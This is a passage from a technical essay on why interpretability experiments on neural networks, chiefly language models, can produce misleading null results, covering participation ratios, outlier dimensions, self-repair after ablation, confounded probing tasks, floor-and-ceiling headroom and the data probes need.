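The instrument described in the first section failed its positive control at the decision token, where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct decides whether to refuse. Known moral directions scored no better there than random ones. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the failure to the activations occupying so few dimensions at that token.

The relevant measure is the participation ratio. Take the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the activations along their principal axes, which are the perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. Then

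participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 100 and the others have 1 each, the ratio is about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis. At the decision token, the ratio ranged from 8.6 to 14.7 across four models (OLMo, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). In the text of the request, it ranged from about 27 to 97 across the three models measured there.

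The instrument computes how much of a direction lies within the subspace spanned by three moral directions. A random direction in n dimensions has on average 3/n of its squared length inside any three-dimensional subspace, so its typical score is about √(3/n). In four thousand dimensions that is about 0.03, and a score of 0.45 would be far above chance. But with only 14.7 effective dimensions, a typical random direction scores about 0.45, so the known moral directions, at 0.40 to 0.47, scored about the same as random ones would.

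This supports testing known directions with the instrument at the exact position of interest, and moving to another position if they don't score higher than random ones. A low participation ratio alone doesn't rule out a position. GPT-OSS-20B also has a low ratio at its decision token, yet its known moral directions scored 0.53 against 0.48 for the null.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests a different measurement for narrow positions, the cosine between two directions that both concern decisions. In OLMo, the directions for refusing and for judging something immoral had a cosine of no more than 0.10, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random pairs. This rules out a strong alignment, but chance could easily have produced it, since two random directions in 15 dimensions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 nearly 30% of the time. The result therefore doesn't establish the active separation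 that Reblitz-Richardson infers from it.

### When a few dimensions swamp the rest

Random directions can be useless for comparison even without a narrow channel. In the text of the request, a single activation dimension carries 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama. In OLMo, no dimension carries more than 1.4%.

Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which is sensible because real directions also reflect that covariance. But in Qwen, almost every direction drawn this way points largely along the oversized dimensions. If the moral subspace also includes some of those dimensions, nearly all random directions appear to lie inside it. The 95th percentile of the random directions' scores was 0.92 in Qwen, 0.36 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo, so a real moral direction in Qwen would have to score above 0.92 to count as a discovery.

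The main remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation before computing anything. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. An alternative is to delete the oversized dimensions. On one test the two remedies gave opposite results. Refusal was above its controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after deletion (0.21 against 0.45–0.55). In such a case, Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the position or the prompt format, because no correction of the null can be trusted.

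Rescaling inside the network causes a related error. To find which components write the refusal direction in OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson added up their contributions and got 3.05 times the true total. OLMo normalises the output of each block before adding it to the activations, but the calculation used the outputs from before normalisation. After the correction, the sum was 0.9999 of the total, and the share from the MLP layers (the feed-forward blocks that alternate with attention) rose from 0.23 to 0.384. The original quality check missed the error because it only required the sum to be at least 90% of the total.

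### After the decision

A layer can also be too late for an intervention. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests, either adding harmful content to a run or removing it, and measured the shift in refusal. At layer 16, removing harmful content had almost no effect in Llama (−0.014) but a large one in OLMo (−0.62). A score for the asymmetry between adding and removing was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo, a difference of 1.03. It looked as if adding harmful content could make Llama refuse but removing it could not stop a refusal.

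Removal worked in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 12 the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, and the difference between the models shrank to 0.26. By layer 16 the model's decision was apparently fixed, so changing the evidence no longer affected it.

The sweep across layers is better evidence for this explanation than the shrinkage in the difference. The 95% interval for the original difference ran from 0.16 to 1.61, which already included the new difference of 0.26, and the preprint gives no interval for the new one. Two measurements of removal in Llama at layer 12 also differed considerably, at −0.11 and −0.57. Even so, researchers can easily follow the rule of varying the layer and comparing models at a depth where the intervention still works in both.

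All these failures come from one author's research programme, and each was demonstrated on only one or two of the four models. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the list contains only the errors someone noticed. It shows that such errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Outputs with no room to move

An intervention can change a variable that the network uses without visibly changing the output, if the output is already near its limit. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.8% of the time (a log-odds of 6), and an intervention lowers the log-odds by 3. The model still refuses 95% of the time, so a handful of trials will probably show no change. If the log-odds had started at 1, the same intervention would have cut the refusal rate from 73% to 12%.

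Reblitz-Richardson encountered this problem with GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. When the reasoning started with text that made a request look harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests. Starting it with text that excused the request changed none of seven refusals into compliance. This was weak evidence that reasoning could push the model only towards refusal, because the model refused those seven requests at baseline anyway, and a true success rate as high as 35% would produce zero out of seven about one time in twenty. With a graded series of excuses, the strongest version changed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat test on the same items.

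In Llama, swapping content between matched requests shifted the model's moral judgements consistently, so the intervention worked. The same swap changed refusal erratically, and the problem there was the outcome measure, because refusal rates were already at 83–100%. Reblitz-Richardson calculated that no practical number of extra requests would have resolved the refusal effect. It makes more sense to choose requests that the model refuses about half the time, or to use a stronger intervention if no such requests exist.

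A new finding that overturns a null result this way needs equally strict testing. Adding a "harmfulness" direction to Llama's activations at first seemed to reverse 23% of its replies, which would have corrected an earlier conclusion that the direction had no causal role. In a later test against 20 random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies, while some of the random ones reversed more than half.

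Sometimes researchers miss an effect because they measure the wrong output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an image network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place and has one unit that responds to beds. Removing (ablating) that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but made the network much worse at recognizing places with beds. A loss of 0.2 percentage points averaged over 365 equally common classes adds up to 73 points, enough for a severe loss of accuracy in one class or large losses in several.

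A null result may also mean that the intervention did not remove the variable. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* compares the leading methods and finds that, in all of them, changing the target property more thoroughly also disturbs other properties more. A method that disturbs other properties less may therefore leave enough of the variable for the network to keep using. In OLMo, a study that copied across only the direction with the most variance would have reported a null. Copying that direction reproduced 1% of the effect that copying all the activations had on refusal, and 5% of the effect on moral judgement. Copying three directions reproduced 31% and 46%.

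### When other components take over

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed units that linear probes had identified as most informative about an image's class. Accuracy dropped only slightly, and only in some cases. Across four image networks, the units that probes identified overlapped only weakly with the units whose removal reduced accuracy. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the reduction better. Some of the informative units may have been unimportant, but removing one unit at a time can't establish this because other units may carry the same information, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes.

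Language models do more than passively duplicate information. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual sentences, such as one naming the sport a baseball player plays. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the predicted word's score. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with the one it produced for another sentence and let later layers respond.

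For most layers and sentences, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they rely on. After the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some MLP layers that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the loss. A layer that contributes 1.0 to the score would then appear to contribute 0.3. Detecting that smaller effect would take about 11 times as many sentences, because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant.

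Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads, in several model families and on general text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Possibly 30% of this repair comes from the final normalisation step rather than from other components taking over. That step divides the activations by their overall size, so when removing a head shrinks them, everything that remains gets scaled up. The amount of repair varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after the removal, so a researcher can't correct ablation effects by multiplying them all by a fixed factor.

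The size of the problem is clearest in GPT-2 small, where researchers have mapped in detail how the model does one task. The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the name. The preprint *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

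Backups are easy to miss. Gong and colleagues prove that while the main components are intact, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed as an irrelevant component. Their method removes the main heads, then measures how much each remaining head's importance increases. It ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examines only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular. The method requires knowing which components to remove first, so it is of little help when the initial search has found nothing.

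Whether real backups are dormant at all is now in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, another preprint, argue that the compensating components were active all along and pushing against the signal. Instead of deleting a signal, they turned it down in steps, from full strength (λ = 1) through zero to fully reversed (λ = −1), while four language models judged statements true or false. A component that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. One that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line:

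contribution = constant + γλ, with γ below zero.

Of 81 downstream directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. The team chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

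If this account is right, researchers could look in the intact model for components that work against the signal, since these may be the ones that compensate. Until someone has tested this more widely, it is safer after a null ablation to remove suspected substitutes together with the original component, and to measure what the remaining components do after the removal as well as whether the final answer changes.

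## Can the task hide the variable?

Even with the right probe, label and recording site, a researcher can miss a variable because of the task. For example, if every test sentence is in the past tense, a probe for tense has nothing to predict. If the sentences break off before the verb, the input doesn't determine the tense. If they are in a language the network never learned, the input does determine the tense, but the network may not compute it. The task can also make a positive result misleading. If every past-tense sentence contains "yesterday", a probe can succeed by detecting that word.

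A task therefore has to meet four requirements: the variable must vary, the input must reveal it, the network must be able to do the task, and no simpler feature may predict the variable. Violating the last requirement usually raises the probe's score, but it can also cause a false negative. A careful researcher checks whether the activations predict the variable better than simple features do, and if the word "yesterday" already predicts it with 100% accuracy, the activations can't do better even if the network represents the variable.

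### Too little variation

Many studies of numerical variables report R², the share of a variable's variation that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the variable).

The same error gives a lower R² when the variable varies less. With a mean squared error of 0.01, R² is 0.90 if the variance is 0.1 but only 0.17 if the variance is 0.012. If the variable is constant, R² is undefined.

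Dai, Gao and colleagues encountered this problem with hidden Markov models in their preprint *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The team gave a language model, Qwen-3-1.7B, only the symbols and probed its activations for the ideal "belief", the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. On longer sequences, they could decode this belief almost perfectly if the probe had enough dimensions. After only four symbols, the beliefs differed less from one sequence to another, and R² no longer followed the pattern seen in longer sequences.

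This result was distorted rather than null, but a researcher who tested only short sequences could draw the wrong conclusion about which layers encode the belief. Dai and colleagues therefore report the mean squared error alongside R². If both are low, the variable probably hardly varied, whereas a low R² with a large error means that the probe predicted badly.

Yes-or-no labels can also hide the variable when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of the sentences are in the past tense, always guessing "past tense" is right 95% of the time, and even a perfect probe can improve on that by only five percentage points.

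### A task the network can't do

A network that can't do a task may never compute the variable the task requires. In the preprint *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a grid-walking task. The model read a list of an ant's moves from the origin, such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", followed by a proposed final position. It had to answer YES or NO to whether that position was correct.

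Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. The researchers measured how well a linear probe on the activations and the model's own margin (its score for YES minus its score for NO) each separated correct from incorrect positions. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

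| Length of path | Proposed position alone | Model's YES–NO margin | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 steps | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| 2–3 steps | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.704 |

A study that used only the long paths would have found almost nothing, although the same kind of probe detected a moderate signal in the same network on short paths. The short paths also had smaller moves, so the number of steps may not be the only reason for the difference. The long-path result of 0.581 more likely reflects a faint signal than no signal, although Villuri and colleagues treat it as an absence. With 1,600 trials split evenly between correct and incorrect positions, its standard error would be about 0.014, or somewhat more because the trials share endpoints.

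Accuracy alone may not show whether a network can do a task. This model answered YES on every trial, for both short and long paths, so its accuracy was 50% on each. It also answered YES on every trial of a logic task, in which it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Yet on that task a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and the model's own margin separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. The margins were mostly higher for valid conclusions, but the margins for both kinds were on the YES side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

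A researcher who screened tasks by the model's answers would have thrown out the logic task, on which the probe worked very well. The margin, or accuracy after adjusting the threshold, is a better screen. On the grid task, a larger 1.7-billion-parameter model was right only 52.5% of the time, but its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, and adjusting the threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

A null result is unsurprising when a network can't do the task, but a probe can still give a positive result, which may be misleading. Dai and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-1B, which predicted the symbols badly. Their probe still decoded the ideal belief from its activations with a high R², but replacing the activations with those from another sequence did not shift the predictions accordingly. The belief depends only on the symbols seen so far, so the probe may have computed part of it itself, as can happen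 when decoding from the retina.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The other two requirements, that the input reveals the variable and that nothing simpler predicts it, can be measured. Garg, whose simple move features served as a baseline for Othello, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a stated set of simple features of the input. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes

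recovered share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the tense experiment by Conneau and colleagues, averaged word vectors gave 89.1% accuracy. If the tense can always be determined from the sentence, the maximum accuracy is 100%, which leaves 10.9 points of headroom above the averaged vectors. The best of the trained encoders scored 91.5%, a gain of 2.4 points, or 22% of the headroom. The worst scored 79.7%, which is 9.4 points below the averaged vectors, or −86% of the headroom.

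The share can be negative because probes can score below the floor. A negative share doesn't prove that the network added nothing, so Garg also describes a version that scores the activations and simple features together, as conditional probing does.

The ceiling matters most when a researcher compares results on different data. Garg tested this with meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Studies disagree partly because of sampling noise, whose variance σ² is reported for each study, and partly because the true effect differs between studies, with an unobserved variance τ². The right weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²).

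Garg trained small transformers on simulated sets of 32 studies. Each network received every study's effect estimate and sampling variance and had to predict the overall effect. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. Computing it requires an estimate of τ², which the network can infer only from how widely the effect estimates scatter. The floor is therefore the best prediction from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is the best prediction from both the variances and the effect estimates. Garg wrote the simulation and so could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly.

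Garg then changed the data to raise sampling noise from a median of 31% of a study's total variance to 71%. The table gives R² for the largest network.

| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Recovered share | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe score fell by more than a third, and the prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest network. These changes don't show that the network's encoding had broken down, because the best possible score also fell, to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because the gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31 while the headroom for the same linear probes fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

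The network may still have made poorer use of what it encoded on the changed data. On the original data, its prediction error was within 3% of that of an ideal statistician who knows τ². On the changed data, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times as large. Some of that gap is unavoidable because τ² had become harder to infer. The recovered share can't show whether poorer use also contributed, because it measures only what a probe can decode.

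### Two ways to lose the headroom

Headroom can disappear because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. Garg calls the first case weak target sensitivity: the variable barely depends on the hidden quantity that the network has to infer. For example, if every study has a sampling variance σ² of 10 and τ² lies between 0 and 0.5, the weight 1/(σ² + τ²) lies between 0.095 and 0.100. A predictor that ignores τ² can estimate this weight almost perfectly, so a network that infers τ² can do little better.

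In the second case, weak identification, the variable may still depend on the hidden quantity, but the input no longer reveals that quantity. With the same numbers, the studies' results have a standard deviation of 3.16 if τ² is 0 and 3.24 if it is 0.5. An estimate of the standard deviation from 32 studies has an error of about 0.4, so no method could tell the two apart, and a probe for τ² would fail even on a perfect network.

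Both happened in Garg's experiment, where the headroom fell from 0.81 to 0.37. Weak identification, which lowered the ceiling, accounted for about four fifths of the loss. In simulated gene-expression data, where Garg could vary the two causes separately, the headroom stayed large only when the variable depended strongly on the hidden quantity and the data revealed it well.

If the floor is too high, the researcher needs cases where the simple features and the variable disagree. If the ceiling is too low, the input needs more or cleaner evidence, such as more studies per set. More test examples would make the scores more precise but would not create headroom.

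Without these reference points, similar scores can mean different things. For a network trained on molecules, Garg's probe predicted one orbital energy with an R² of 0.56. Simple chemical descriptors already gave 0.39 and the full description gave only 0.63, so the probe recovered 69% of the narrow range between them. For neurons recorded while an animal's arm was pushed, a probe predicted one component of the force with an R² of 0.57. The floor there was about 0 and the ceiling about 1, so the probe recovered 58% of a range four times as wide.

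The recovered share has three weaknesses. Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate the ceiling by fitting models to the full input, and an estimate that is too low makes the share too high. The share is also unstable when headroom is small. With a headroom of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the probe score changes the share by 50 percentage points. Finally, the share depends on which features the researcher counts as simple. Garg recommends choosing these features before seeing any probe scores and, where no choice is clearly right, reporting results for several sets, from poorest to richest.

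### Geography, truth and the user

Garg also applied the method to published claims about language models, computing the floor from the text alone. The true ceilings are unknown, so Garg set them to 1, which can only make the recovered shares too low.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, reported that the language model Llama-2 encodes the coordinates of places. Garg's floor, a baseline that predicted coordinates using only counts of short letter sequences in each place's name, reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States, presumably because names reflect the local language. The published probes still closed 63–77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, so the claim holds up at these two scales. Within New York City, the floor was 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37). The published scores there were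 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one, so borough names and street numbers could explain them.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a linear direction that separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, a classifier that used only letter and word sequences did little better than chance. On number comparisons, however, the same kind of classifier was right 97–99% of the time, so a probe could hardly do better. A better test is to train on one dataset and test on another, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish–English translations. The text classifier then fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%, which is 94% of the possible improvement over the text classifier.

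The results on user demographics were the least conclusive. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94–98%. Garg's text classifier scored 92–98% on the same conversations, and each probe's accuracy was within the classifier's margin of error. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the user's attributes, so nearly all the information was in the text. Garg says such accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user. The probes' lack of improvement over the text classifier is therefore not evidence that it doesn't.

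Villuri and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked models to write conclusions and used probes to predict whether these were correct. In a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the activations. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without a probe. The logic task with YES-or-NO answers only partly avoided this problem. A probe given the proposed conclusion without the premises still scored 0.817, largely because negated sentences tended to sound implausible. When the wrong conclusion only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, that probe's score dropped to 0.592, while the probe that also had the premises scored 0.915. Most of the room to improve on the probe without premises was therefore in the role swaps.

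### Correcting for format can remove the signal

When simple features alone allow high accuracy, researchers usually remove them from the activations and probe what remains. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for three kinds of reasoning in the language model Qwen3-14B, in the preprint *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction, which means choosing the best explanation. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

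The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject and number of answer options, so the probe may have been detecting which benchmark a question came from. To test this, the team used a regression to predict the activations from the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

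The warning about the original 100% is justified, but the correction would have produced the same result even if the network did encode the kind of reasoning. The deductive questions all came from one benchmark, the inductive ones from another and the abductive ones from the third. Removing the benchmark's identity from the activations therefore subtracts the average activation for each kind of reasoning. All three groups then have practically the same average, so a linear probe has nothing to learn.

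Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have removed real signal, and suggest that future work correct only for the number of options and the response length. That narrower correction still wouldn't separate reasoning from subject matter. The probe was still nearly perfect when they compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, but those benchmarks also differ in topic and style.

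Their other two tests don't supply the missing evidence. In the first, they compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. With several hundred solutions, that difference is about five standard errors, so the solutions did differ somewhat between benchmarks, for whatever reason, although they treat the result as a sign of one largely uniform strategy. In the second, they tried to correct wrong answers by pushing activations towards another kind of reasoning. This fixed 40.0% of the answers, against 31.7% for random directions, but with at most 15 questions the difference is about one question.

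The loss of signal is gradual when the label and the confound (the unwanted feature) are only partly correlated. Suppose that the activations contain the label plus unrelated noise, and that the label has a correlation of r with the confound. Removing everything that the confound predicts linearly leaves

remaining signal variance = (1 − r²) × original signal variance.

If 95% of deductive questions come from one benchmark and 95% of inductive questions from another, with equal numbers of each, the correlation r between reasoning type and benchmark is 0.9. Correcting for benchmark then leaves only 19% of the signal variance, and a study would need roughly five times as much data to have the same chance of detecting a weak signal. At r = 1, no signal remains to detect, however much data the study has. A null result after this correction is therefore weak evidence unless the study reports how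 strongly the label and the confound were correlated.

A better solution is to break the correlation when building the dataset. In the preprint *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four language models for what a user's request requires, such as looking something up, calculating or changing something in the outside world. They combined three such yes-or-no properties into eight classes. For half of their training data, they wrote "families" of eight requests about the same scenario, one for each class, so that the topic didn't predict the label. The other half came largely from existing benchmarks, with different sources for different classes, so some confounding remained in that half.

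They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model has to check a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. On these requests, the probes were 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points more accurate than the best text-only classifier. The team chose the wording to mislead, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to ordinary requests. But the gap does show, without subtracting surface cues from the activations, that the probes picked up more than those cues.

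### Newton's laws and predicted orbits

A network may also do its task well without the variable a researcher expects. This possibility is central to a dispute over whether networks that predict orbits learn Newtonian mechanics.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but its force predictions were poor. When the team searched for a formula that described these predictions, they found incorrect laws that varied from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb specific to its task.

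Unlike probing, this test measures how readily a network applies a variable to a new task, and a network could encode the force without readily applying it. Newton's laws also aren't needed to predict an orbit. A planet that orbits a single star follows an ellipse, as Kepler knew before Newton, so a network given enough earlier positions can fit the ellipse and continue it. And because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, a test whose target is the force instead of the acceleration has to supply the mass in some other way.

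Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training and got a different result. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers instead of discrete tokens, and added noise to the earlier positions during training. The network then learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its attention to the most recent positions, so that it couldn't use a long stretch of the orbit, they found the gravitational force in its activations.

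The two results are compatible, because the teams trained their networks differently and used different tests. The later study suggests that Vafa and colleagues' null result depends on the training set-up and shouldn't be extended to transformers in general. It doesn't show that their network had encoded a force that they overlooked.

Probing for force also requires a floor. If a network keeps three successive positions x₁, x₂ and x₃, recorded at short, equal intervals of Δt, then

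acceleration ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt².

The acceleration is a weighted sum of positions, so a linear probe could read it from the stored positions even if the network never computed it. To show that the network computed it, a probe on the network's activations would have to do better than the same probe applied directly to the input positions.

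## How much data does a null result need behind it?

A probing study needs enough training examples for the probe to find the direction that encodes the variable, and enough test examples for the researcher to distinguish the probe's score from chance. Too few of either can produce a null result even when the network plainly encodes the variable, and a large test set can't make up for a badly fitted probe.

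### Finding the direction

A simplified case shows how many training examples a probe may need. Suppose each activation vector is its class average plus random noise. The noise is equally strong in every direction ("round") and the same for both classes. Let d be the number of dimensions and D the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise along any one direction.

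A researcher who knew the two averages could project every activation onto the line through them. The projections would form two bell curves whose centres are D apart, and a threshold halfway between the centres would correctly classify a share Φ(D/2) of the activations, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For D = 2, that share is 84%.

In practice, the researcher has to estimate the line, for example by averaging n training examples of each class and subtracting one average from the other. Each average has an error variance of 1/n in every dimension, so their difference has an error variance of 2/n. Over d dimensions, the error has a length of about √(2d/n). In a high-dimensional space it is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so by Pythagoras the estimated difference has a length of √(D² + 2d/n). The cosine between the estimated and true directions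 is then D/√(D² + 2d/n), and the probe picks up only that share of the separation:

accuracy ≈ Φ( D² / (2√(D² + 2d/n)) ).

The table gives the result for d = 4,096, a typical size for a language model with a few billion parameters.

| Training examples per class | Accuracy, D = 2 | Accuracy, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 69% |

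With 100 examples per class and D = 2, the fitted direction is about 78 degrees away from the true one. Weaker variables need far more data. If D is halved, the probe needs 16 times as many examples to reach the same accuracy, as long as estimation error dominates.

These numbers depend heavily on assuming that the noise is round. If the noise and the class difference occupied only 50 dimensions, 100 examples per class would give 81% instead of 59%. Real activations are strongly correlated, and Reblitz-Richardson's participation ratios, mostly below 100, suggest that their effective dimension can be much smaller than 4,096. Correlations can also make detection harder, because subtracting averages doesn't reduce the weight of directions where the noise is large. A probe can correct for this by estimating the noise's covariance, but in 4,096 dimensions that requires about 8.4 million numbers.

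Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, also affects how much data a probe needs. Without it, a linear probe with fewer examples than dimensions can usually fit its training labels perfectly, largely by using noise. A very strong penalty on squared weights turns logistic regression into the subtraction of averages described above. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights can do better if only a few of the activations carry the variable.

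### How many examples real probes need

Real probes can need far fewer examples than the formula implies. In an unreviewed single-author preprint, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. One set of probes was trained to detect high-stakes situations from the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT. With 40 training examples per class, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, and increasing the total from 80 to 590 examples added at most 0.024. For a variable with a best possible AUROC of 0.98, as here, the formula with 4,096 dimensions would predict an AUROC of only about 0.66 from 40 examples per class.

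Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed a median of 164 examples to reach half of their total improvement, compared with 22 for high-stakes situations. With 80 examples, the instruction probes scored between 0.60 and 0.80, depending on which model had written the conversations, and two of the four curves were still rising at 590 examples.

Checkervarty traces most of this difference to variety. For any one kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples of that kind gave half of the improvement, whichever variable the probe had to read. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, while one trained the same way for instruction-following scored 0.80, so an instruction probe needs training examples of nearly every kind. These are only three variables, but they suggest that a null result can come from a training set that is large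 but lacks the kinds of example on which the probe is tested.

In one case, the model that generated the training conversations received only a definition of instruction-following and an example. A probe trained on 80 of these conversations scored 0.55, which looks like a null result, and training on 590 raised the score only to 0.67. The same type of probe scored 0.98 when trained on the evaluation data itself. More examples of the same quality would probably not have closed that gap, but plotting the score against the number of training examples would at least have shown that the probe was still improving. If the curve is still rising at the largest size, the probe has not yet had enough data. If it is flat, the researcher should look for a different cause.

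Often only one class is scarce. Researchers detecting dishonest replies, for instance, may have a handful of these and thousands of honest ones. The 2/n in the formula then becomes 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 10 positive examples, raising the number of negatives from 10 to 1,750 reduces this sum from 0.2 to 0.1006. Adding more negatives cannot reduce it below 0.1, the value for 20 examples of each class.

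Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in the workshop paper *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that extra negative examples helped mainly when there were few positives. With 1 to 10 positives, adding many negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. They also had a language model write new positives from the real ones. Adding a moderate number helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but tenfold and twentyfold expansion made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the generating model's style. Both tasks included only examples for which the probed model could give the right answer, which may have made the tasks easier.

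### Do sparse autoencoders help when data are scarce?

The formula predicts lower accuracy in higher dimensions, so describing the activations with fewer relevant numbers would help. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. If the variable corresponded to a few of these features, a probe could ignore the others and would need less data. With D = 2 and 100 examples per class, reducing 4,096 dimensions to 128 would raise the predicted accuracy from 59% to 78%.

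*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with baseline probes trained on ordinary activations. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no datasets, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and the core ones were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B. The sparse probes used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other methods, including a small neural network.

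A researcher with little data can't know in advance which method will work best, so the team simulated having to choose one. For each dataset, they selected the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data, once with only the baselines available and once with the sparse probes added. Adding the sparse probes produced no average improvement at any training size. On last-token activations, sparse probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets.

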